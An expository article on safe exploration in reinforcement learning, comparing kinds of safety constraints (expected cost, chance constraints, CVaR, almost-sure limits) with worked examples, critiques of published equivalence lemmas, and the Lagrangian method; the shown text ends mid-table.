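# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how the type of safety constraint changes what an agent may explore

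## What does a safety constraint take away from an agent that is still learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and shifts towards whatever behaviour earned more. Nobody gives it the right answers in advance, so it has to explore by taking some actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn this way without doing unacceptable damage. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and hit people working nearby.

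A safety constraint limits what an agent may do, which reduces the performance of an agent that has finished learning. An agent that is still learning also loses information, because it never sees the results of actions it may not take. How much it loses depends on the kind of constraint and on what the agent knows when it starts.

### States, actions and policies

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice may be random. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the sequence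 of states and actions in that run.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward:

R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all sources of randomness.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover that collects rock samples on Mars. Each state is a square of the map, each action is a drive to a neighbouring square, and the reward is the scientific value of what the rover finds. The rover could compute the best route in advance if it had a complete map of values and dangers, but it doesn't, so it must visit squares to learn which are valuable and which are dangerous. As *Safe Exploration of State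 and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out, an agent that explores at random has to enter an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable.

### Cost as a separate signal

A designer could penalise danger through the reward. OpenAI's post explains why this goes wrong with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In an invented example, careful driving completes 4 trips an hour with no collisions, and reckless driving completes 10 trips with one collision. If each trip earns 10 and the fine is 50, reckless driving earns 50 an hour and careful driving earns 40, so the agent learns to drive recklessly. Any fine above 60 would reverse that, but if the fare rises to 20, the fine has to exceed 120. The designer wants fewer collisions but has to specify a fine, and cannot check before training which behaviour it will produce.

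Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two things apart. Besides the reward there is a cost, a number that records how unsafe each step was, and the designer states how much cost is acceptable. In the notation of Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, the whole problem fits on one line:

maximise R(π) subject to f(π) ≤ 0

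The function f expresses the safety condition. Most commonly, f(π) = C(π) − d, where C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the threshold, but f can take many other forms.

Researchers worked on safe exploration before they settled on this formulation. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) computed a second policy for getting back, alongside the exploring policy. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in a list of AI safety problems. Three years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for it. They also addressed the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour, since somebody has to write the cost function too and a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent. They replied that cost functions, like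 reward functions, can come from human feedback. They also conjectured that a rule against striking people would carry over from one task to the next, whereas a reward for assembling widgets would not. This is a fair case for separating costs from rewards, but it only partly answers the objection, because a constraint still protects only against harms that the cost function records. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), describes the constrained Markov decision process as the prevalent formalism in the field.

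### What is safe and what the agent can show to be safe

The feasible policies are those that satisfy the constraint in the true environment. This set does not depend on what the agent knows, so it stays the same as the agent learns.

A learning agent cannot determine the feasible set, because f depends on transitions and costs it has not yet observed. It has only a certified safe set, which contains the states or actions it can show to be safe from the information it has so far. Early in training, this set may be tiny even where nearly everything is harmless. In one grid world in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, the agent has to treat a move to the south-east as unsafe purely because of the information available at that moment.

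Murali and colleagues' rover shows how certification works. Every square s has an unknown safety score g(s), and the square is safe if the score reaches a threshold h. From noisy measurements the algorithm computes an interval that contains g(s) with high probability. Call its lower end l(s). If the score can change by at most L per metre, then any square at distance D from s must be safe whenever

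l(s) − L·D ≥ h

If h = 0, L = 2 and the measurements so far give l(s) = 6, the inequality covers every square within 3 metres of s. If the rover stays at s and measures again, narrowing the interval until l(s) = 8, the radius grows to 4 metres, which enlarges the certified set without any risk. The algorithm uses the upper ends of the intervals to identify squares that might still turn out to be safe. It discards squares that fail even this more lenient test and explores to resolve the undecided ones, always from squares already certified.

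A state can have a good score and still lead unavoidably to failure. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives the example of a tightrope walker who has just lost balance. Nothing bad has happened yet, but a fall is unavoidable. The paper's safe sets therefore have to be closed, meaning that each safe action leads only to states where the agent has another safe action. Murali and colleagues add that the rover must be able to reach a new square from its current safe set and return.

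The same idea applies to whole policies. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep a set of environment models consistent with the data so far, and certify a policy only if it would meet the cost budget in the worst of them. As data rule out models, more policies can be certified.

The best feasible policy may well fail this test at first. An agent that seeks reward only among the policies it can already certify might never collect the data that would certify a better one. It sometimes has to go where it expects little reward because a measurement there would enlarge the set of policies it can certify. Reinforcement learning always involves a trade-off between exploiting what the agent knows and exploring what it doesn't, and a constraint adds a third goal, expanding that set. Several earlier algorithms handled expansion first, in a separate phase that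 ignored reward. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to the ordinary reward and pursues all three goals at once.

They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a cautious policy trained in a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the starting policy, and measured cost satisfied the constraint throughout learning. The constraint limits expected cost, so this result does not show that the car never touched a tyre.

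### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A constraint may apply only to the final trained policy, or to every policy the agent runs during training. In the first case, the agent may crash any number of times while it learns, so the constraint does not limit exploration. This is reasonable in a simulator. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be inadequate for some tasks, especially those in which AI systems interact with people, and so expected training to move into the real world.

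Many methods called "safe" belong to the first case. Roderick and colleagues observed that constrained methods of their time could learn about danger but guaranteed safety only at deployment. Six years later, Murali and colleagues made a similar complaint that most theoretical guarantees hold only once the policy has converged, or only on average.

Wendl and colleagues apply the stricter demand to every episode. If the agent runs policies π₁, π₂, …, π_N, one per episode, then C(πₙ) ≤ d must hold for every n. The early policies may earn little reward, as long as the accumulated shortfall against the best safe policy (the regret) doesn't grow too fast. To distinguish safety during training from the safety of the final policy, Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the average cost over the whole of training, along with the final policy's reward and whether it meets the constraint. Algorithms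 whose final policies earn the same reward and meet the constraint can still differ widely in average cost during training.

"Safe throughout training" can also mean either that each step is safe with high probability or that the entire run is, and Roderick and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A long run needs the second guarantee. If each step independently carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% in 1,000 steps and over 99% in 5,000.

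### Why the agent must know something beforehand

No algorithm can provide such a guarantee without prior information. Suppose an agent has two available actions, and that in one possible environment the first is catastrophic and the second harmless, while in another the reverse is true. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it acts, because its first observation comes after its first action. If it chooses at random, taking the first action with probability p, it fails with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them it fails with probability at least a half.

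Several papers conclude that an agent needs prior knowledge to explore safely. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states that an agent with no information cannot avoid violations with high probability while it explores. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) says the same of a simple control system with two unknown numbers, and adds that the knowledge must be sufficient, because if the range of possible values is too wide, no controller is safe across all of it. The paper found no earlier work that quantified how much knowledge is enough. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls some violations inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge. That seems too strong, because Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe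 Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, proved that with high probability their agent, which starts with quite limited knowledge, explores everything it can safely reach without a violation.

Turchetta and colleagues give their agent a safe starting set, a few states that someone has judged safe beforehand. They write that safe exploration is "hopeless" without one. The set can be a single state, provided some action leads from that state back to itself.

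An agent that knew only a starting set of safe states could never leave it, so these methods also assume that the safety function is smooth, meaning that similar states have similar safety scores. If the score could jump arbitrarily from one square to the next, measuring one square would give no information about its neighbors. The constant L in the rover example is an assumption of this kind, and if the terrain changes faster than L allows, the rover could certify a cliff as safe. Roderick and colleagues use analogy instead of closeness. Their agent receives a function that relates state-action pairs with similar dynamics, so practice on a rope a few feet off the ground can certify steps on the high rope.

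An agent can also start with a backup policy, a complete, cautious way of behaving already known to be safe, and fall back on it when its own policy might not be. The backup can come from expert demonstrations, old data or a simulator. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* assumes a backup whose expected cost is below the safety threshold by a known margin. Without that margin, the agent would have no room to try anything riskier.

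The agent may also have a complete or partial model of the environment. Murali and colleagues and Turchetta and colleagues both assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so only the safety of the destination is uncertain. Roderick and colleagues instead assume that the agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous but has to learn where the others lead, so it could end up in the tightrope walker's predicament. Wendl and colleagues consider, among other options, an intermediate case in which the agent has a simulator with a known limit on its error.

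Finally, there may be an emergency stop. OpenAI's post gives the example of shutting down a robot arm whenever a person comes too close, and notes that such simple physical measures will not always be possible. Some theory assumes a much stronger version. According to Wendl and colleagues, the guarantee for an earlier algorithm, MASE, requires a stop action that can in effect halt time in any state, an assumption they call restrictive. A robot arm can nearly meet this assumption by freezing in place, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent action.

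## What kinds of safety constraint are there, and can one stand in for another?

The general form f(π) ≤ 0 does not specify f. To define it, a designer has to decide which quantity to limit, how reliably the limit must hold, and whether it applies throughout training or only to the finished policy. Papers often combine these separate decisions in one formula, and formulas that look alike can permit very different behaviour.

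### What to measure, how surely, and when

A constraint can apply to a state (whether a robot is on the stairs), a single step (how fast it is moving now) or a whole trajectory (how much energy it used on a trip). *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) sorts constraints mainly in this way. Cumulative constraints limit the sum or mean of the costs in an episode. For instance, an electric car must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Instantaneous constraints must hold at every time step. A formula can check some of these, such as a speed limit, but in more complex systems the agent has to learn a function that recognises violations. The agent can therefore obey a speed limit from its first step, but it cannot obey a rule against losing its balance until it has some idea of which movements cause that.

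Safety constraints differ in how surely they must hold. The weakest kind applies only on average, so a single episode may exceed the threshold as long as the mean over many episodes stays below it. The strongest is an almost-sure constraint, which must hold with probability 1. Chance constraints and conditional value at risk (CVaR) lie in between. A chance constraint allows violations in a set fraction of episodes, say 5%. CVaR is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the highest-cost 10%. If that fraction grows to 100%, CVaR becomes the ordinary average, and as it shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the usual way to apply CVaR, which is to replace the expected cost with it and leave the rest of the problem unchanged.

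When a constraint applies and how strictly it limits each episode are separate choices. Like Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER, the method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) must keep every policy it runs within an expected-cost limit, but this doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. Its guarantee holds for all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ. That probability covers bad luck in the learning process, such as misleading data, but not bad luck within an episode, which the expected cost already averages over. With δ = 0.01, a designer can be 98% confident that every policy had an acceptable expected cost, yet one episode may still go far over the limit.

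In practice, when an algorithm guarantees safety tends to vary with the type of constraint. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list ten algorithms for almost-sure limits on single steps, and nine of them guarantee safety during training. The two they list for an almost-sure limit on total cost guarantee it only after learning has converged. This is plausibly because an agent that can predict the cost of its next step can refuse that step, whereas an episode's total cost depends on everything the agent does later.

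### Seven formulas

The same survey reduces the common constraints to seven formulas. In the table below, s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h, c is the cost of a step, U is the set of unsafe states, and 1(s_h ∈ U) equals 1 when the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The threshold is d for a cost and δ for a probability, and d_h is a threshold that can vary by step. P denotes probability, and each sum runs over the steps of one episode.

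| Constraint | Formula | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σ γʰ c(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ d | The average cost of an episode |
| State constraint | E[ Σ γʰ 1(s_h ∈ U) ] ≤ d | The average number of unsafe visits in an episode |
| Joint chance constraint | P( s_h ∈ U for some h ) ≤ δ | The share of episodes with any unsafe visit |
| Expected step-wise cost | E[ c(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ d_h for every h | The average cost of step 1, of step 2, and so on |
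| Almost-sure total cost | P( Σ γʰ c(s_h, a_h) ≤ d ) = 1 | The cost of every episode |
| Almost-sure step-wise cost, fixed limit | P( c(s_h, a_h) ≤ d ) = 1 for every h | The cost of every step |
| Almost-sure step-wise cost, changing limit | P( c(s_h, a_h) ≤ d_h ) = 1 for every h | The cost of every step, where the limit can change along the way, as on a road |

The name "state constraint" is misleading, because the formula limits only the expected number of visits to unsafe states and doesn't necessarily keep the agent out of them. With γ = 1 and d = 1, a robot satisfies it by spending one step in the unsafe region in every episode, or 100 steps there in one episode out of 100. Only d = 0 rules the region out. As the survey notes, the state constraint is mathematically an expected-cost constraint with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else.

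The expected step-wise limit also allows individual episodes to exceed it, because it applies to the average across episodes. If the limit on step 50 is 0.1, a policy may incur a cost of 1 at that step in one of every ten episodes.

Several constraints in the literature, including CVaR, fall outside the seven. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include another, a limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount. The survey mentions limits on the variance of the return (which suit finance), rules in formal logic or ordinary language, and returnability, the requirement that the agent can still get back to a known safe state. Returnability isn't a limit on cost, but a designer could turn it into a state constraint with d = 0 by adding every state of no return to U. This would require knowing beforehand which states those are.

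### Three routes across a field

Suppose an agent has to cross a field by one of three routes, with undiscounted costs. Route A gives a reward of 4 and has no cost. Route B gives a reward of 7 and crosses two rough cells, each with a cost of 1. Route C gives an average reward of 9, but one time in ten the agent falls into a pit, which has a cost of 10 and no exit.

| Constraint | Permitted routes | Best permitted reward |
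|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 2 | A, B, C | 9 |
| Total cost at most 2 with certainty | A, B | 7 |
| Probability of any costly step at most 0.15 | A, C | 9 |
| No costly step | A | 4 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 2 | A, B | 7 |
| Returnability | A, B | 7 |

Route C has an expected cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1, half that of route B, so by this measure the route with the pit is safer than the one with two bumps. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to expected-cost limits because a policy can meet them despite rare catastrophes if enough of its other runs are safe.

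The chance constraint permits C and forbids B, which may seem backwards. It depends only on whether a costly step occurs, not on how costly it is, and route B has a costly step every time while route C has one only one time in ten. A chance constraint therefore makes sense only if the designer has correctly classified which states are unsafe. If U contained the pit but not the rough cells, the same constraint would permit all three routes.

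CVaR treats the routes as the designer probably wants here. The worst tenth of episodes on route C are the ones that end in the pit, so their average cost is 10, which rules the route out. But CVaR doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the pit. If the chance of falling were 1% instead of 10%, only a tenth of those worst episodes would end in the pit, and CVaR would drop to 1. Route C would then be allowed again, though a limit that must hold with certainty would still exclude it.

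For the same threshold on total cost, some of these constraints imply others. If the total never exceeds 2, then the average of the worst 10% of episodes (the CVaR) cannot exceed 2, and if the CVaR doesn't exceed 2, neither does the overall average. The CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint, because if 10% or more of the episodes cost over 2, the average of the worst 10% would be over 2. None of these implications holds in reverse. An expected-cost limit restricts rare events only weakly. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of at most 2 means that at most 20% of episodes can cost 10 or more. To reduce that figure to 1% by this argument, the designer would have to lower the threshold from 2 to 0.1, which excludes route B even though its cost never exceeds 2.

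*SteinGate* handles rare events by applying a function to each episode's total cost before taking the average. The function can rise steeply near the dangerous range, which gives high-cost episodes more weight in the average. If the function squares the cost, for example, the average is 4 on route B and 0.1 × 100 = 10 on route C, so a limit of 4 permits route B and forbids route C. If the function equals 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the average is the probability of exceeding the threshold, so a chance constraint is also a limit on an average. The drawback is that the average is no longer a sum of per-step costs, and most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on such sums.

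Sharp thresholds also make constraints sensitive to small changes in cost. If each rough cell on route B cost 1.05 instead of 1, the route's expected cost would rise by only 0.1, but the probability of exceeding a budget of 2 would jump from 0 to 1. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives this sensitivity as one reason chance constraints on total cost are harder than expected-cost constraints. A small error in the agent's model can move episodes across the threshold and change which policies count as feasible.

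### From a total budget to a limit on each step

Designers often want to replace one constraint with another because their algorithm can't handle the one that expresses what they mean. The survey by Wachi and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of replacement that work. An exact replacement allows the same policies as the original constraint. A conservative one allows only some of those policies, so it is safe to use but may exclude the best policy.

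The main exact replacement turns an almost-sure total budget into a limit on each step. The agent keeps track of its remaining budget η, which starts at d. After a step with cost c, the update is

η(next) = (η − c) / γ

and the rule at every step is c ≤ η. To see why this works, take γ = 1 first. If every step costs no more than what is left, the budget never falls below zero, so the total never exceeds d. Conversely, if some step costs more than what is left, the budget becomes negative, and since no cost is negative, it can never recover. The total then exceeds d. Division by γ changes only the units. The original constraint counts a cost at step h as γʰ times its size, so the same unspent amount covers a larger cost later on. The argument holds for each trajectory separately, so it also holds for "with probability 1".

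With a budget of 3 and costs of 1, 0 and 1, the remaining budget runs as follows:

| | Start | After cost 1 | After cost 0 | After cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 3 | 2.22 | 2.47 | 1.63 |

With discounting, the budget grows with every harmless step. Six such steps after the last column of the second row would bring it to 3.07, more than the agent started with. An agent could do damage, wait, and do damage again for as long as the episode lasts. If the budget stands for something that doesn't replenish, such as fuel or an allowed radiation dose, the designer needs to set γ = 1.

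The proof requires that costs are never negative. If a step could restore some of the budget, as recharging a battery does, an agent could exceed the budget early and still finish within it. The step-wise rule would forbid that trajectory, although the original constraint permits it.

The replacement also means that the agent's state must include its remaining budget, because which actions are permissible depends on the costs incurred so far. The rule also doesn't prevent dead ends like the tightrope walker's. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent with a limit of 0.1 in a state where every action costs 0.5. The paper's algorithm, MASE, needs a stop action for such cases.

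A designer may prefer a step-wise limit that is tighter than the whole remaining budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an expected budget and notes that a policy can meet it and still take isolated unsafe actions. It therefore derives a limit for each step from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and other information about the situation. Such a limit can prevent the agent from using the whole budget at once, but it is no longer an exact replacement for the total budget. If an agent with a budget of 3 and ten steps left must keep the cost of each step below 0.3, it can never take a step with a cost of 1, though the total budget allows three such steps.

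### Where the claimed equivalences fail

The survey extends the remaining-budget argument from limits on total cost that must hold with certainty to limits on expected total cost. Its Lemma 2 states that an expected-cost constraint is a special case of the expected step-wise constraint, with the limit at step h set to the expected remaining budget at that step. The inequalities in the proof are correct, but the expected remaining budget depends on the policy's expected total cost up to that step, so the limits vary with the policy. The survey's definition of the step-wise constraint, however, uses fixed numbers as limits.

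The equivalence fails when the step-wise limits are fixed numbers. Consider a two-step episode with γ = 1, where the policy sets the expected costs of the first and second steps, x and y, independently between 0 and 1. A total budget of 1 allows every pair with x + y ≤ 1, which forms a triangle in the unit square. Fixed step-wise limits, x ≤ d₁ and y ≤ d₂, form a rectangle. A rectangle that contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are within the budget, also contains (1, 1), whose total expected cost is twice the budget. The largest rectangle that fits inside the triangle has d₁ = d₂ = 0.5 and covers half of its area, so fixed limits that respect the budget exclude at least half of the feasible policies in this example. A discount factor below 1 changes the slope of the boundary but doesn't make the feasible region a rectangle.

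One can repair the lemma by adding the running total to the state and limiting its expected value at the last step. This gives fixed limits and the right set of policies, but it defeats the purpose because the agent learns nothing about what it may do at earlier steps.

The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues defines a "generalized safe exploration" problem, the last row of the table of seven, and states that the almost-sure total budget, the fixed step-wise limit and the state constraint can all be transformed into it. The first two transformations are sound, but the third, Lemma B.2, would turn a limit on an average into a rule that must hold with certainty. The proof defines the cost of a step as the probability, under the policy, of being in an unsafe state at that time. The limit is based on the average number of unsafe visits the policy has made before then, so both the cost and the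 limit change with the policy.

The equivalence again disappears if the costs and limits stay fixed. For example, an agent might reach a fork where the left path is safe and the right path leads through one unsafe state. One policy goes right 5% of the time and another 50%. A limit of 0.1 expected unsafe visits permits the first policy and forbids the second. A rule that must hold with probability 1 either permits both or forbids both, because the two policies can produce the same trajectories and differ only in how often each one occurs.

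The paper excludes this example by assuming deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. It adds that its core ideas extend to random policies, but this lemma does not. Even with deterministic policies, randomness in the environment alone can recreate the problem. Suppose a delivery robot finds the left gate open half the time and the right gate open the other half. Behind each gate, it can take a safe detour or a shortcut through one unsafe state. A limit of 0.5 expected unsafe visits permits the shortcut behind either gate but not behind both. A rule about individual steps has to allow each shortcut, because some feasible policy uses it, so the rule cannot forbid the policy that uses both. A limit that depends on the robot's history doesn't help, because the robot at the left gate has the same history whatever it would have done at the right one.

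The paper is also inconsistent in placing constraints on expected cumulative cost outside its general problem, because a state constraint is one of these, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe visit. If the device in Lemma B.2 were acceptable, it would bring the other expected-cost constraints into the general problem as well.

At the left gate, the robot cannot decide whether the shortcut is acceptable unless it knows what it would do at the right gate. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) describes the same difficulty for chance constraints. The best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, which couples all the decisions. Fixed step-wise rules remove this coupling, and they are safe if they are strict enough, for example if they forbid both shortcuts. Ayton and Williams derive a rule that applies to each history separately and guarantees that the overall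 chance constraint holds. Their planner ran tens to hundreds of times faster than linear programming, and its solutions were on average a few percent worse than the best. So a conservative replacement can sacrifice little solution quality, at least for planning problems like theirs, in which the agent already has a model of the environment.

### Counting visits to bound a probability

The most common conservative replacement concerns the joint chance constraint. Let N be the number of unsafe visits in an episode. Whenever there is at least one visit, N is at least 1, and therefore

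P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

This is a form of Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that at least one of several events occurs by the sum of their probabilities. If the expected number of unsafe visits is at most δ, so is the probability of at least one unsafe visit. An ordinary expected-cost constraint, which many algorithms can handle, can therefore stand in for a chance constraint. The sum must be undiscounted, because discounting makes late visits count for less. The survey includes this condition, but the 2023 paper omits it.

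How much the replacement gives away follows from an identity:

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × (average number of visits in the episodes that have any)

The bound is exact if every unsafe episode contains exactly one unsafe visit, as when the first violation ends the episode. If visits cluster, the bound is too high by a factor equal to the average number of visits per unsafe episode. Suppose that the pit on route C holds the agent for the remaining 20 steps and that each step counts as a visit. The probability of an unsafe visit is still 0.1, but the expected number is 2. A chance constraint with δ = 0.15 permits the route, but the replacement, which limits the expected number of visits to 0.15, rejects it. To pass, the agent would have to fall in less than once in 133 episodes.

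The size of a cluster also depends on how often the designer checks the agent's state. A drone that spends two seconds too close to a wall makes 2 unsafe visits if the designer checks once a second and 20 if ten times a second, though the danger is the same. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) reports that the gap between the summed bound and the true collision probability grows as the checkpoints along a path become denser. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) attributes this to correlation over time. A vehicle that is off course at one moment is probably still off course at the next, and Boole's inequality does not account for that.

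Some methods give every time step its own share of the allowed risk. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) sets out the principle that the joint constraint holds if the probability of a violation at each step h is at most δ_h and the shares δ_h add up to no more than δ. With δ = 0.05 and 100 equal shares, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.0005. Equal shares are stricter than a limit on the total risk. If the agent meets one dangerous moment and 99 harmless ones, it cannot use the harmless steps' unused risk at the dangerous one, so the allocation has to give more dangerous steps larger shares.

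Boole's bound and the exact chance constraint also lead to different behaviour after a violation. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares the two in path-planning problems for a simple vehicle. Under the exact constraint, an unsafe trajectory is penalised once, however long the vehicle stays in the restricted area, so after entering, it continues through by whichever path is otherwise best. Under Boole's bound, every further step inside adds to the penalty, so leaving sooner reduces it. If a longer stay does more harm, Boole's bound, though considered cruder, matches the designer's intention better. The exact constraint suits cases where the first violation already does all the harm possible.

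### Learning under the exact constraint and under its replacement

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds showing that the chance constraint offers a better trade-off between reward and safety than the cumulative one. This is expected, because the cumulative constraint, when used as a replacement, excludes policies that the chance constraint permits. But the chance constraint has been difficult to use in learning. Most algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in the policy would change the constraint, and probabilistic constraints had no explicit formula for this gradient. Chen and colleagues supply one, and then a version with less variance. The underlying problem is that a whole episode yields only one bit of information, safe or unsafe, and doesn't reveal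 which of the agent's actions made it unsafe.

In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) look for a compromise between the Boole replacement and the exact chance constraint. They slide a window of N + 1 consecutive steps along the episode and count a window as safe only if all its steps are safe. The constraint is the Boole replacement when N = 0, because each window is a single step, and the exact chance constraint when N equals the length of the episode, because there is only one window. For every value in between, they prove that the chance constraint holds if the expected number of unsafe windows is at most δ.

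The method comes close to the exact constraint when N is very large, but raising N does not always bring it closer, contrary to the paper's description. A single unsafe step in the middle of an episode makes one window unsafe when N = 0 and six when N = 5. For isolated violations, N = 5 is therefore six times as strict as the plain replacement (N = 0).

Their experiments used N = 5 all the same and did well with it, probably because the algorithm doesn't enforce the window constraint directly. It pays the agent a bonus at each step where the last six steps were safe, and it raises or lowers the bonus according to how often whole episodes turn out safe. The window only shapes the learning signal. In six simulated tasks with 200-step episodes, the target was for 95% of episodes to be entirely safe. These are three of the results, each with average reward first and the share of safe episodes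 second:

| Task | Single steps (N = 0) | Window (N = 5) | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374; 0.60 | 380; 0.87 | 3; 0.61 |
| Car, circle | 55; 0.75 | 64; 0.82 | 27; 0.96 |
| Car, reach | 1.18; 0.89 | 1.69; 0.88 | 0.01; 0.97 |

The window version earned more reward than the single-step version in five of the six tasks and was clearly safer in most of them, but it never reached 95%. Only the whole-episode version did, in two tasks, with much less reward. The single-step version fell short in all six tasks, although in theory it is the conservative one. A replacement constraint is conservative only about which policies satisfy it, which doesn't help if the learner ends up with a policy that violates it.

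*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) reports the same obstacle with robots. The paper extends a training method to accept chance constraints directly, and emphasises that these are not equivalent to expected-cost constraints. But learning tended to stall with the direct version, possibly because the signal is so sparse. The experiments therefore went back to a cumulative cost, smoothed so that it also discourages the agent from approaching the edge of the safe set.

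They also used a discount factor below 1 because it worked better in practice, and they calculated how much this weakens the guarantee. If an episode has n steps, the probability of a violation is at most δκ instead of δ, where κ is the average of 1, 1/γ, 1/γ² and so on up to 1/γⁿ⁻¹. The humanoid's episodes had 500 steps (10 seconds at 50 decisions a second). For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.999, the bound is about 0.065, a modest loss. For γ = 0.99, it is about 1.5, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. At that discount factor, a violation at the last step counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the first. Dividing the permitted risk by κ restores the guarantee but makes the constraint far more conservative.

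A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground while squatting, and a small Crazyflie drone learned to avoid moving obstacles. In simulation, a much smaller share of episodes had a violation than with the same learning algorithm and no constraint, and the policies then ran on the real machines without further training. On the squatting task, a fixed penalty in the reward did about as well once its weight was right, though the right weight varied a lot between tasks. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some of the conditions of their theorems, including the number of trial runs per update, so the theorems don't guarantee the low violation rates they measured.

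## What may an agent try when only its expected total cost is limited?

An expected-cost constraint, C(π) ≤ d, limits only the average total cost of an episode. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most methods for constrained Markov decision processes limit cumulative costs in this way. Such a limit allowed the route with the pit in the earlier three-route example, and in general it does not forbid any state.

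### Why no state is off limits

Let x(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. The constraint is then a single limit on a weighted sum:

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

The constraint does not limit the cost of any single action. With a budget of 2 per episode, an agent can take an action that costs 1,000 once every 500 episodes on average, if its other actions cost nothing.

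The same holds for whole policies. Suppose the safest policy has an expected cost C_min below the budget, and some dangerous policy has an expected cost C′ above it. Before each episode, the agent tosses a weighted coin and runs the dangerous policy with probability p and the safest one otherwise. The combined policy meets the limit as long as

p ≤ (d − C_min) / (C′ − C_min)

With d = 2, C_min = 1 and C′ = 101, the agent may run the dangerous policy in one episode out of 100. So if any policy can reach a state, some feasible policy can reach it too. A budget of zero would close off all costly states, but Gu and colleagues warn that this may lead to very poor reward.

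The best feasible policy often uses this freedom. In the earlier driving example, careful driving earned 40 an hour with no collisions, and reckless driving earned 100 with one collision. If the limit is 0.2 collisions an hour, the best policy drives recklessly one hour in five and earns 52 on average. This example shows that an optimal policy may have to be random even with one constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that this can happen when there are several.

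### Raising the price of danger

The most common way to enforce the limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The agent maximises

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. The weight acts as a price for cost, like the fine for collisions that the designer had to guess in the driving example. Here the algorithm searches for the right fine itself. It runs the current policy, measures the cost, adjusts the price and improves the policy at the new price:

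λ(next) = max(0, λ + α(measured cost − d))

The step size α determines how fast the penalty λ changes. Suppose the limit is 0.2 collisions an hour, α = 35, and the car's software always chooses the driving style with the higher value at the current λ. Careful driving is always worth 40, and reckless driving is worth 100 − λ.

| Hour | λ | Worth of reckless driving | Choice | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
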